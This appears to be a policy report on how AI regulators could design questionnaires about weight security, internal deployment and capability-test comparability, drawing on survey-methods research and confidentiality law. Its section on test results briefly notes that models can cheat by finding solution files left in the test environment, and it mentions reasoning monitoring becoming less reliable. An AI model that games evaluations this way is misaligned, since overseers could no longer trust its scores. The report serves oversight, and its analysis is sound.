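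5. How many times in that period did testers working with the company's permission try to obtain the weights?
6. In how many of those attempts did they obtain all or part of them?
7. How many other unauthorised attempts to obtain the weights did the company detect in that period?
8. Describe the most recent change the company made to these protections because of a test, an attempted theft or an audit. Say what happened, what changed and on what date. (300 words at most.)

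The first seven items take a number or one of the alternatives in the table, such as "not measured". A company that ran no tests would enter zero for item 5 and "not applicable" for item 6, so that readers wouldn't mistake a lack of tests for a perfect defence.

The items deliberately avoid naming techniques such as encryption or special hardware. The MOPS included a question about where factories put up display boards showing their output, and managers pointed out that they could share the same figures without boards. If a regulator asks about one particular protection, a company that found a better one will look careless. If the regulator instead asks how many people could copy the weights, the company gets credit for any method that reduces that number.

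The last item is open-ended because no list of options could cover every change. It also asks for one dated event, which is harder to answer with boilerplate than a general request to describe measures. A company that has changed nothing must either say so or invent a change.

### Closed forms and scored interviews

A regulator could also interview developers instead of using a form, and have trained staff score their answers. Economists have used both methods to measure the quality of factory management, so the two can be compared.

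The World Management Survey, which began in 2004, uses open questions. An interviewer telephones a plant manager and talks for about 45 minutes, starting with a question like "Can you tell me how you monitor your production process?" and asking for examples until the practice is clear. The interviewer then scores each topic from one to five against a written grid. For monitoring, a one means tracking is ad hoc, and a five means staff at every level continuously see how the plant is performing. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016), in *International Data on Measuring Management Practices*, explain that the managers do not know they are being scored, and the interviewers know nothing about the firm's performance. On some calls, a second interviewer listens silently and scores the same answers (World Management Survey, *WMS Methodology*).

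The MOPS covers similar topics with 16 closed questions. For example, managers report how often their plant reviews its performance indicators by choosing from a list that runs from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and the average is the plant's management score.

| | World Management Survey | MOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Open questions by telephone, scored by interviewer | Closed questions by post or online |
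| Response | Voluntary, about 40 per cent | Mandatory, about 78 per cent in the first round |
| Cost per response | $400 to $500 | About $35 |
| Correlation between two managers at one firm or plant | 0.51 | About 0.55 |

The 2016 comparison by Bloom and colleagues rates the interviews as more accurate, because an interviewer can probe and a manager can't simply choose the best-looking option. The last row of the table gives little support for this. The interviewers went back to 222 firms, with a different interviewer and a different manager each time. For the MOPS, an administrative error did the work: the bureau sent reminders to plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a second person filled in the form. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, used these duplicates to estimate how much of the variation in scores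 was measurement error. If two answers share the same true value and have independent errors, their correlation is

variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

A correlation of 0.55 therefore means that about 45 per cent of the variation is error. The equivalent figure for the interviews was 49 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair to the interviews, since their figure includes disagreement between interviewers as well as between managers. It also doesn't capture errors that both managers share, because their scores will still agree if everyone at a plant exaggerates by the same amount.

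Both surveys do measure something real. In the MOPS, a plant that scored 0.1 higher had labour productivity about 14.5 per cent higher on average, before allowing for other differences between plants, and higher-scoring plants were less likely to close in the next five years. But a measure that is good enough for research on 35,000 plants can still be too rough for judging one of them. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.172, so if error makes up 45 per cent of their variance, the typical error is about 0.12. Because both scores in a comparison contain error, two plants would have to differ by more than roughly 0.32 for one to be 95 per cent confident that the difference was not just noise. Plants at the 25th and 75th percentiles scored about 0.52 and 0.74, so even the difference between them falls below that threshold.

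This suggests that AI regulators should not add up answers on safety practice into a single score and rank developers by it. Counts of people or tests should be less noisy than judgments about management, if the company has the records.

Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of closed forms in *The International Empirics of Management*, their study of MOPS-style surveys in 14 countries. Such forms can establish which structures a firm has but not how fully the firm uses them. A manager can list a plant's indicators, but nobody checks how many of them anyone looks at. Similarly, an AI company could truthfully report a monitoring system whose alerts go unread.

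The main safeguard in the interviews was hiding the purpose of the questions, which a regulator cannot do. European law requires it to state the purpose in its request, and even without such a rule, a developer's lawyers would work out what a good answer looks like. The regulator might still use the other half of the technique by having staff score written answers with the company's name removed, though there are so few developers that staff would often guess whose answer it was. If two people scored each answer separately, using a grid written before the answers arrived, their disagreements would at least show where the grid is unclear.

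Cost is a much weaker reason to use closed forms here than it was for the Census Bureau. Interviewing 15 developers at $500 each would cost $7,500. Interviewers who understand AI security would charge much more than business students, but the total would still be small. It probably makes sense to use closed questions for facts that the regulator needs to compare, then have technical staff interview every developer about how its practices work. Audits would still be needed to establish whether the answers are true.

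### Two proposed questions about internal AI use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions about how developers use their own models internally, covering what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. The questions are offered as examples of what to disclose, and the paper leaves the design of standard templates to later work, so most are understandably not yet ready for a form. Applying the rules to two of them shows how much work remains.

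One of their four priority questions asks what proportion of changes to the training pipeline, the software and settings that produce new models, "is reviewed by a human expert and what reviewing methods are used". It does well on the first rule, because it asks for a proportion instead of an assurance. But it asks two things at once, gives no period and leaves "change", "reviewed" and "expert" undefined. A repaired version might be:

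*(a) How many changes to the code or settings used to train the company's models took effect between 1 April and 30 June? (b) How many of these did a person other than the author open and approve before they took effect? (c) How many of the changes in (a) did an AI write?* A separate item would then list review methods.

A company's software can count how often someone does what the revised wording asks, "open and approve", but a person can approve a change in two seconds without reading it. The percentage also still doesn't account for the size of each change, so a company that checks nine trivial edits and skips one major rewrite will report 90 per cent. No wording fixes this entirely, so it would be a good subject for the interview.

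The other question concerns inference, the computing used to run a finished model. Charnock and colleagues ask companies for "the proportion of internal inference allocated to IDMs vs. non-IDMs", where IDM stands for internally deployed model. They do specify a period, the month before publication, but companies that publish at different times will report on different months. They also let companies measure in operations, hours of chip time or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Suppose that in one month a developer's research model processes 10 billion tokens and its smaller public model 30 billion, and that each token takes the research model ten times as much computation. The developer could correctly report the research model's share as 25 per cent, measured in tokens, or 77 per cent, measured in operations.

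The categories are also unclear. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by what it is used for, so a public model counts if staff use it for AI research. Yet they explain this question as a comparison between internal and public models, so it is unclear where a public model that staff use for research belongs. It would be simpler to ask how many operations internal use of each model took between 1 and 30 June, and whether the public could use that model on 30 June. The regulator could then calculate the shares itself. It would first have to find out whether developers record operations or only hours.

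### Testing the questions

*Designing Establishment Survey Questionnaires* (Phipps, Butani and Chun) concludes from work at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that different ways of testing a form reduce different kinds of error. Four testing methods seem worth the effort for a safety questionnaire.

**Visits about records** come first, so that the regulator knows what each company can retrieve before anyone drafts a question.

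In **cognitive interviews**, likely respondents work through the draft form with a researcher and explain what each term means to them and where they would look for each answer. The Census Bureau interviewed 27 respondents before the first MOPS and visited 32 establishments before the second. It used the first round of those visits to find problems and the next to check the fixes. It also ran two rounds of interviews for its 2025 questions on AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), and replaced one item on applications and technologies with separate items on AI techniques and business functions.

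An AI regulator should test each module on the kind of person who will fill it in, and then on the lawyer who will approve it, because people's jobs can affect how they read a question. In the 2015 tests, most respondents worked in finance, and they often took questions about using "data" to make decisions to mean only financial data. A lawyer and a security engineer may likewise read "access" differently.

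**A pilot** tests the whole process, including internal approval, and shows which items come back blank or late. In **follow-up interviews**, interviewers ask people who have submitted a form how they arrived at each figure. These interviews would also correct the impression, common among the Slovenian businesses, that an agency must be satisfied if it says nothing.

All of this becomes harder when there are only a dozen companies and the regulator will question every one of them. An ordinary agency can test on a few firms and survey thousands of others. Suppose that three of twelve developers would misread an item, and the regulator interviews four developers chosen at random. The chance of meeting at least one of the three is

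1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 75 per cent,

even if every interview reveals the misreading. If only one developer would misread it, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and that one could be the company that the regulator most needs to understand. The answer is to interview all twelve, which is still fewer than the Census Bureau interviewed for its first MOPS.

If every large developer takes part in the first round of testing, the second round has to use people who have already seen the first draft and heard it explained. They will probably understand the new wording better than a newcomer would. Testing with former employees, security auditors and smaller developers below the legal threshold can show whether the wording is clear to newcomers, but not whether the large developers keep the records needed to answer the questions.

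A developer also has a greater stake in the result than a factory manager helping the Census Bureau did. It might call a question confusing because the answer is embarrassing, or say that a record does not exist to avoid producing it. Asking to see the system helps, as does comparing companies. If eleven developers can produce a dated access list, a twelfth that cannot needs a good explanation. Separating the staff who run the tests from those who enforce the law might make people more open, though a developer may not believe the separation is real.

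A regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by writing a description of a fictional developer, with its access lists, contractors and test reports, and asking staff at every real developer to fill in the form for it. If the fictional company has 46 employees and 14 contractors with access to its weights, a respondent who enters 46 has left out the contractors. Because the true value is known and the same for everyone, any difference between the answers comes from how people read the question. Nobody has to reveal anything about their own company. The exercise cannot test whether real records exist, since the fictional ones are always complete, but it measures how comparable answers are more directly than an interview does.

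The first compulsory round will still turn up problems, so it would be wise to treat it as a pilot and hold off comparing companies until staff have discussed the answers with each one. Delaying repairs to a question for too long can make it harder to change. The Census Bureau added two questions on data to the first MOPS after testing had finished. When it tested them for the second survey, respondents found them vague, but the bureau kept the wording so that the results would stay comparable with the first round.

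A regulator with a dozen respondents can avoid that choice by asking the old and new versions of a question side by side for one round. If a developer answers 46 to the old question about access and 60 to the new one, the regulator learns how much of the change in that company's figures came from the wording.

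## How can test results from different developers be made comparable?

A test score exists only because a developer ran a test, unlike the number of people with access to a company's weights, which is the same whether or not a regulator asks for it. The developer's decisions about how to run the test can change the score more than a real improvement in the model would.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of how a test's format can affect its results. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new o3 model and the older o1 had both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether models can fix problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the organisation that wrote the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model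 must pick out every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had also used an early version of the questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. But anyone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

### What changes a score

The Virology Capabilities Test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. Two developers can run the same benchmark at different stages, one on the finished product and the other on a version from before the end of training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), new versions usually follow within weeks, so even an honestly reported score may soon apply to a model that nobody uses.

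Safeguards complicate the scoring because a model may refuse to answer. Suppose a developer asks 100 dangerous questions, and the model refuses 40 and answers 60, getting 45 right. The score is 45 per cent if refusals count as failures, 75 per cent if they are left out, and 85 per cent if they count as successes. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that OpenAI counted refusals as successes for GPT-6 Astra, on the view that a model that declines may well be able to help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) classifies refusals separately from correctness on several tests. Both choices are defensible, but a regulator can't compare the resulting scores unless it knows how many refusals there were.

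Developers can also test a version trained not to refuse. This usually gives a better idea of what a thief could do with the weights, but the extra training can damage the model's abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them. It is safer to ask for results from both versions.

**Elicitation** covers the prompts, tools, attempts and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that scores varied with the general instructions and tools given to the model, and that very good tools may hide differences between models. Some models put their multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta used another model to extract the intended answers before scoring. A developer that skipped this step would report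 a lower score for a model with the same knowledge.

Models can also cheat, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. A developer that reads the transcripts and disqualifies those attempts will report a lower score than one that doesn't check.

The **grader** matters whenever a task has no single right answer. Developers often use another AI model to grade answers to such tasks against a list of criteria. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had a model grade the same 400 pieces of code five times to see how often its verdicts changed. Scores could vary because the model judged the same criterion differently or because the researchers generated a new list of criteria. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders favour models from their own family.

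Developers often compare a model with a **human baseline**, the score of people who took the same test, but the groups tested can be very different. *VISTA* (2026) describes three game-based benchmarks whose baselines came from 486 members of the public, 106 people recruited online, and two computer science students. In the benchmark with 486 participants, the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7 per cent from nine participants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine people would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, so a model at 80 per cent might be above or below the true human average.

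Finally, the **test items** can favour one model over another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that at least one of five chosen models had got wrong. This sensibly excludes questions that every model can answer, but it puts the five at a disadvantage against an equally capable model outside the group.

### Ten attempts and fifty questions

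Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task, and every attempt is independent. With one attempt per task, it will score about 10 per cent. If the developer allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent.

Two companies could therefore report 10 and 65 per cent for the same model, and both would be telling the truth.

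A regulator that wants both figures has to ask for both. Knowing the number of attempts is not enough to convert one into the other, because real attempts are not independent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent succeeded in 19.5 per cent of runs, from which the formula would predict that it solved 82 per cent of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 35 per cent. It failed 83 tasks every time and solved ten every time, so extra attempts made a difference on only the other 35.

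The relevant score depends on the danger. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and keep trying until one does, so the relevant score is whether any of ten attempts succeeds. Someone with ten different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is right, so the single-attempt score is more informative in that case.

For some purposes, a model has to succeed every time. Kelly and colleagues took 544 questions that people find easy and grouped them into sets of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a set, they averaged 86 per cent. If a developer claims that a safeguard works 97 per cent of the time, the regulator should ask how often it works on every repetition and rewording of the same request.

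The number of questions limits how much any of these scores can tell a regulator. If a model gets 60 per cent on a test with 50 items, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

60 ± 1.96 × √(60 × 40 / 50) ≈ 60 ± 14,

or from 46 to 74 per cent. Suppose another developer's model scores 70 per cent on 50 different items of the same kind. The interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +29 points, so the regulator can't tell which model is better. Narrowing the interval for one score to 5 points either way would take about 370 items.

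Running the same 50 questions again can show that a score is repeatable, but not that a model would do equally well on new questions. One coding agent, for example, solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, a difference of little more than one percentage point. A developer that calculates its margin of error only from such repeated runs can make a small test look very precise. The questionnaire should therefore ask separately for the number of items and the number of runs.

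### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It lists 28 items, in six groups, that a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark. Graders give each item a full point, half a point or nothing.

*Threat relevance* covers the kind of attacker the developer has in mind, how that attacker would cause harm, and which ability of the model would help. The developer must also give a sample question and explain which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. STREAM also requires the developer to disclose whether it chose these cut-offs before seeing the results. *MERCI Cards* (2026), for example, set no minimum scores before its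 evaluation. Its system averaged 0.92, but it would have failed on two of the measured qualities if the minimum had been 0.80 for each. Someone who had already seen these scores could have chosen a rule that the system passed or one that it failed.

*Test construction, grading and scoring* has the most criteria, because many decisions can make a test easier. A developer that used 50 questions from a longer test has to explain how it picked them, since it could have picked the easiest. It must also describe the answer format, any departure from the test designer's method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, readers need to know their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If an AI graded them, the developer must name the model, describe its instructions and report whether anyone compared its grades with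 an expert's.

*Elicitation* includes the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing limits used in testing. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing.

Under *performance*, developers report the average result, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and often the best result. The best result matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Developers also report results under other conditions, such as with different tools, or state that they didn't try any. This makes it harder to publish only the most reassuring result.

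The *baseline* criteria cover who took the test, how the developer recruited them, and how much time, help and pay they received. People who are rushed or bored will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, every increase may look small even as the total becomes alarming.

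Finally, *interpretation* connects the scores to a decision. The developer states its conclusion about the risk, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how much the model might improve over the next few months, and any serious disagreement among staff. It also reports how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A regulator would want to know if one developer gave its team three weeks and another with identical scores gave its team an afternoon.

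Some of this information could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers black out parts of a sample question, or leave out sensitive details, without losing points. To do so, they must show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it. A regulator with a secure way to receive the details could serve as that body.

STREAM grades how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could earn every point with a badly flawed test if it described the test well enough for others to see the flaws. Two developers with perfect grades might also have used different tests, and then their test results still wouldn't be comparable.

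Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and explaining what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 11 of 20 for o3.

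All three graders had helped write STREAM, but two people usually graded each test independently, and the graders sent the results to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for spring 2025, so other developers were probably disclosing less. The grades are too old to describe current practice.

Reed and colleagues used version 1 of STREAM, the latest available in October 2025. It covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. The common format that Delaney and colleagues propose for reports on internal use would follow STREAM where possible. Most of a regulator's work would be turning requests to "describe" something into fields with a fixed set of answers.

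### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on people to fill in a report and grade it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that collects published results and marks what is missing. Their framework has five categories that follow the life of a test:

- *Design* covers what the test should measure and how its authors built it, so that readers can judge whether it measures the right thing.
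- *Before execution* covers the plan, the scoring rules and checks for whether models have already seen the questions.
- *Execution* covers the settings and logs that someone would need to repeat the test.
- *Lifecycle* covers access to the data and later maintenance, since a test can go out of date.
- *Reporting and publication* covers what the developer disclosed and whether others can reproduce it.

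The software uses this information to produce four signals: whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether results from different sources are comparable. It gives no grades or rankings. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, treats "every absent field as a claim not made".

Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5 per cent of the separate combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The most common gaps were the limit on the length of an answer and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied about 17 per cent. Some of these settings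 may appear in documents that the project didn't collect, but a regulator would have the same difficulty assembling comparable results from whatever companies happened to publish.

For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same measure, 94 contained results that differed by more than the project's threshold of 5 per cent. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so exceeding it doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. On a 50-item test, a difference of three questions would exceed the threshold.

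These signals would work well as an automatic check on a completed questionnaire. If a developer left the token limit blank, for example, the software could ask for it before accepting the form. (The token limit controls how much a model can write while working on a problem.)

### Who should choose the test, and who should run it?

Better documentation explains why two scores differ but doesn't remove the difference. A regulator could require every company to run a common test, let each company report its own tests in full, or run the tests itself.

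| | Common test under a fixed protocol | Companies' own tests with full metadata | Regulator runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | High, if companies follow the protocol | Low, because the tests differ | Highest |
| Obsolescence | Regulator must keep replacing the test | Companies can update tests quickly | Regulator must keep replacing the test |
| Training to the test | High risk once companies see the items | Companies can choose tests that suit their models | Low risk if the items stay secret |
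| Cost | Moderate for both sides | Lowest for the regulator | Highest for the regulator |

Whether results from a **common test** are comparable depends on its protocol. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring every model the same way, but using the same prompts only if the test's purpose requires it. A prompt that suits one company's model may confuse another's, and a regulator that wants to know the most each model can do would then underestimate the second model. The regulator could fix the test items, grader, number of attempts and computing limits, and let each company write its own prompts.

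Companies would then need questions to practise on. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a test's items to improve the prompts and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With a 50-item test, that leaves at most 15 items for the final score, and a score of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 25 points. A separate practice set and a final test of several hundred items would be better, but would require more runs. Ten attempts at each of 400 items, with safeguards on and off, comes to 8,000 runs per model.

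Shared tests also go out of date quickly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90 per cent on popular benchmarks. The exam excluded any question that leading models could answer. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), three well-known models scored between 2.7 and 8 per cent when it came out in early 2025. Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4 per cent, as Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports. A regulation that names a particular benchmark could be obsolete before the first results arrive. It would be better for the law to require "the current test" and let the regulator update it.

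Companies that run the test themselves will see the questions, and a later model could learn the answers in training even if nobody intends to cheat. The regulator would therefore need new questions each round. As with a reworded question, it could use the old and new sets side by side for one round.

Companies already run their own tests, which can keep up with new abilities. But metadata can't show whether 40 per cent on one company's test is better or worse than 60 per cent on another's. An easy improvement would be for every company to run its test on the same freely available reference model. If that model scored 20 per cent on the first test and 70 per cent on the second, the first test was harder for it, and the regulator could take this into account. The conversion would not be exact, since a test can be hard for one model and easy for another. The regulator would also have to trust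 the companies' figures. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of three large cloud companies and found that none of them cryptographically signs its results, so a reader has no technical proof of what the service tested or found.

If the regulator runs the test, the same staff can apply the same rules to every model and keep the questions secret. The European Commission already has the power to conduct its own evaluations. But a developer can read questions sent to a model on its own computers, so the regulator would need either a binding promise not to store them or a copy of the model on a machine that the developer can't read.

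The regulator's staff will also know less about each model than the people who built it, and may fail to bring out its full ability. The network advises outside evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This can catch a bad prompt or a faulty copy of the model.

The regulator could also hire evaluators. SecureBio has already run biosecurity assessments of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before their release. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that outside bodies should produce every benchmark score that companies publish with a new model. It recommends non-profit evaluators with several sources of funding, so that no single company or government could threaten their survival.

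The best arrangement is probably to combine a common test with the companies' own tests. The regulator, or an evaluator it hires, could run the common test on each company's most capable model, keeping it small and using new questions every round. Companies would report the results of their own tests with full metadata and a score for the reference model. The common test would allow comparisons between companies, and the companies' tests would cover dangers the regulator hadn't thought of.

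### Choices that do not appear in the score

Even complete metadata describes only the tests a company decided to report. Suppose the safety limit on a 50-item test is 50 per cent and a model's true success rate is 55 per cent. The model has about a 20 per cent chance of scoring below the limit by luck. If the company ran three such tests with different items and reported only the lowest score, the model would have about a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of appearing safe.

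Differences in testing effort create the same problem. One company might try three prompts and stop at a score of 42 per cent, while another might try thirty and reach 55 per cent with an equally capable model. The second company would look more dangerous because it tested more carefully.

In November 2026 Martino Lena proposed that the European AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make judgments of this kind, including when to stop testing. Each developer would record its choice at each point and the principle behind it. The Office could then identify and challenge outliers, but it would not prescribe the choices. One of Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. More testing could have measured the change, but someone still had to decide whether it was acceptable.

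The proposal would fill a gap, but asking for principles may produce well-written justifications and little else. As with questions about security, it is safer to ask for dates and counts: when the company set its limit, how many prompts it tried, when it stopped, and how many tests it left out.

### A specimen block of questions

The block below could follow these instructions: *Complete one block for each test of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws that the company finished between 1 April and 30 June, whether or not it published the result. An "item" is a task that the company scores separately. An "attempt" is one complete try at an item. Give counts rather than percentages.*

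The answers come from a fictional developer.

| Question | Specimen answer |
|---|---|
| 1. (a) Attacker the test concerns (b) Ability it measures | (a) Criminals without expert training (b) Breaking into websites |
| 2. (a) Name and version of the test (b) Items in the full test (c) Items used (d) How the company chose them | (a) WebFlaw 2.1 (b) 400 (c) 400 (d) Not applicable |
| 3. (a) Model version and date (b) Differences from the released version (c) Release date | (a) M7, 12 June (b) Released version has safeguards (c) 20 June |
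| 4. Safeguards active during the test | None |
| 5. (a) Tools (b) Token limit per attempt (c) Reasoning effort | (a) Browser and code runner (b) 64,000 (c) Highest available |
| 6. (a) Prompts tried (b) Practice items used to choose between them | (a) 12 (b) 80, none of them among the 400 |
| 7. Attempts per item | 10 |
| 8. Number of attempts that were (a) correct (b) wrong (c) refusals (d) struck out for cheating | (a) 1,960 (b) 1,890 (c) 110 (d) 40 |
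| 9. Items solved in (a) at least one attempt (b) every attempt | (a) 272 (b) 104 |
| 10. (a) Grader (b) Grades that a person checked (c) Grades that the person changed | (a) Program that checks whether the break-in worked (b) 200 (c) 6 |
| 11. Human baseline: (a) people (b) qualifications (c) time allowed per item (d) items attempted in total (e) items solved | (a) 14 (b) Professional security testers (c) 4 hours (d) 280 (e) 118 |
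| 12. Correct attempts by the reference model under the same conditions | 920 of 4,000 |
| 13. (a) Result that would have delayed release (b) Date the company set it | (a) 2,400 correct attempts (b) 3 May |
| 14. (a) Date of the last attempt (b) Reason for stopping | (a) 18 June (b) Planned end date |
| 15. (a) Other tests of this ability started in the period but not finished (b) Reason | (a) 1 (b) Software fault |
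| 16. (a) Details withheld from the public version (b) Who has seen them | (a) Sample item and answer (b) Regulator's technical staff |

The regulator can calculate whichever score it needs from these counts. The model succeeded in 49 per cent of single attempts, solved 68 per cent of the items at least once in ten attempts, and solved 26 per cent in all ten. The human testers solved 42 per cent. The regulator can also see from the dates that the company released the model two days after the test ended, and could start the interview by asking about this.

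## Do promises of confidentiality make companies more candid?

The developer in the specimen block told the regulator that it released its model two days after the last test. A real developer might be less candid if it expected a competitor, a journalist or a prosecutor to read the answer. Regulators therefore often attach a *confidentiality pledge* to a questionnaire. This is a promise, which may or may not be legally binding, about who may see the answers and what they may use them for.

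A confidentiality pledge can contain four separate promises: that the regulator will not publish the answers, will not share them with other agencies, will not use them in enforcement, and will store them securely. Suppose a developer reports that a former employee kept access to its model weights for a week after leaving. If the regulator fines the developer over that answer, the developer will probably disclose less next time, even if the regulator kept its promises on publication, sharing and storage.

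### What the law allows a regulator to promise

| Law | No publication | No sharing | No use in enforcement | Secure storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPSEA (US statistical data) | Yes, if the data identify a company | Yes, except for statistical work | Yes | Controlled access, with prison for leaks |
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Yes, unless the president decides otherwise | Unclear | No | Prison for leaks, but no storage rules |
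| SB 53, summaries on internal use | Exempt from public-records requests | Only staff who need to know | No | "All necessary precautions" |
| AI Act, Article 78 | Yes, for trade secrets and other protected information | No, authorities may exchange it | No | Cybersecurity and deletion duties |

CIPSEA is the only one of these laws that prevents answers from being used for enforcement. Under *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, officials who collect information for exclusively statistical purposes may not use it for anything else. An official who wilfully leaks the information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. A company that admits something embarrassing to a statistical office therefore runs little risk that the rest of the government will use it against the company.

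An AI safety regulator can't pledge, as statistical agencies do, to use companies' answers only for statistical purposes. The U.S. *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* defined "nonstatistical purpose" to include any regulatory or law enforcement use that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of an identifiable respondent. Using a developer's answers to decide whether it has met its safety duties fits that definition. A government could ask a statistical office to run a separate survey and give the regulator only the totals, but with so few developers, even the totals might reveal individual answers.

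Section 705(d), which covered the American survey of 2024, is much narrower. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, it protects information that the president considers confidential or that the company asks to keep confidential. The Federal Register proposal extended this protection to every answer. But the section only restricts publication and disclosure, so it would not stop the department from acting on what it learned. Until 1970 the statute also had a clause on immunity from prosecution for people compelled to testify, but it did not cover companies.

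The Defense Production Act is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B* (2026) moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The funding measure that included this change has since become law, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A regulator that bases its confidentiality pledge on a temporary law should tell companies what will happen to their answers after the law expires.

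The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has large developers submit summaries of risks from internal use to the state confidentially. The law permits forwarding incident reports and employee reports to the legislature and other agencies, but does not mention forwarding these summaries. In the documents they publish, developers may redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redaction was justified.

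Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to respect trade secrets, secure the data they receive and request only what is strictly necessary. They may still exchange confidential information with each other and, under suitable agreements, with regulators outside the EU. The article does not stop the AI Office from using an answer to justify a fine. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. If the AI Office wants to compare a developer's answers over several years, it should probably state that purpose in its first request.

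Even a promise about enforcement can have gaps. The US Census Bureau gave companies a second copy of its economic census forms to keep. The bureau kept its own copies secret, but in December 1961 the Supreme Court ordered the St. Regis Paper Company to give its copies to the Federal Trade Commission (Mayer 2002, *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*). Congress extended confidentiality to companies' copies in October 1962. If an AI regulator requires developers to keep working papers, the law should specify who else can demand them.

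### What the experiments found

Most experiments on confidentiality pledges tested individuals, not companies. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, combined the results of earlier experiments to test whether stronger assurances improve response to surveys. They found no general effect, but assurances had a small, statistically significant benefit when the questions were sensitive.

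Dillman, Singer and Clark tested two versions of a confidentiality assurance on census forms sent to 30,000 households and found no significant difference in return rates. Telling people that the law required an answer did raise the return rate, even when the notice appeared only on the envelope. But a returned form isn't necessarily candid, as the rough estimates in the Slovenian trade survey showed.

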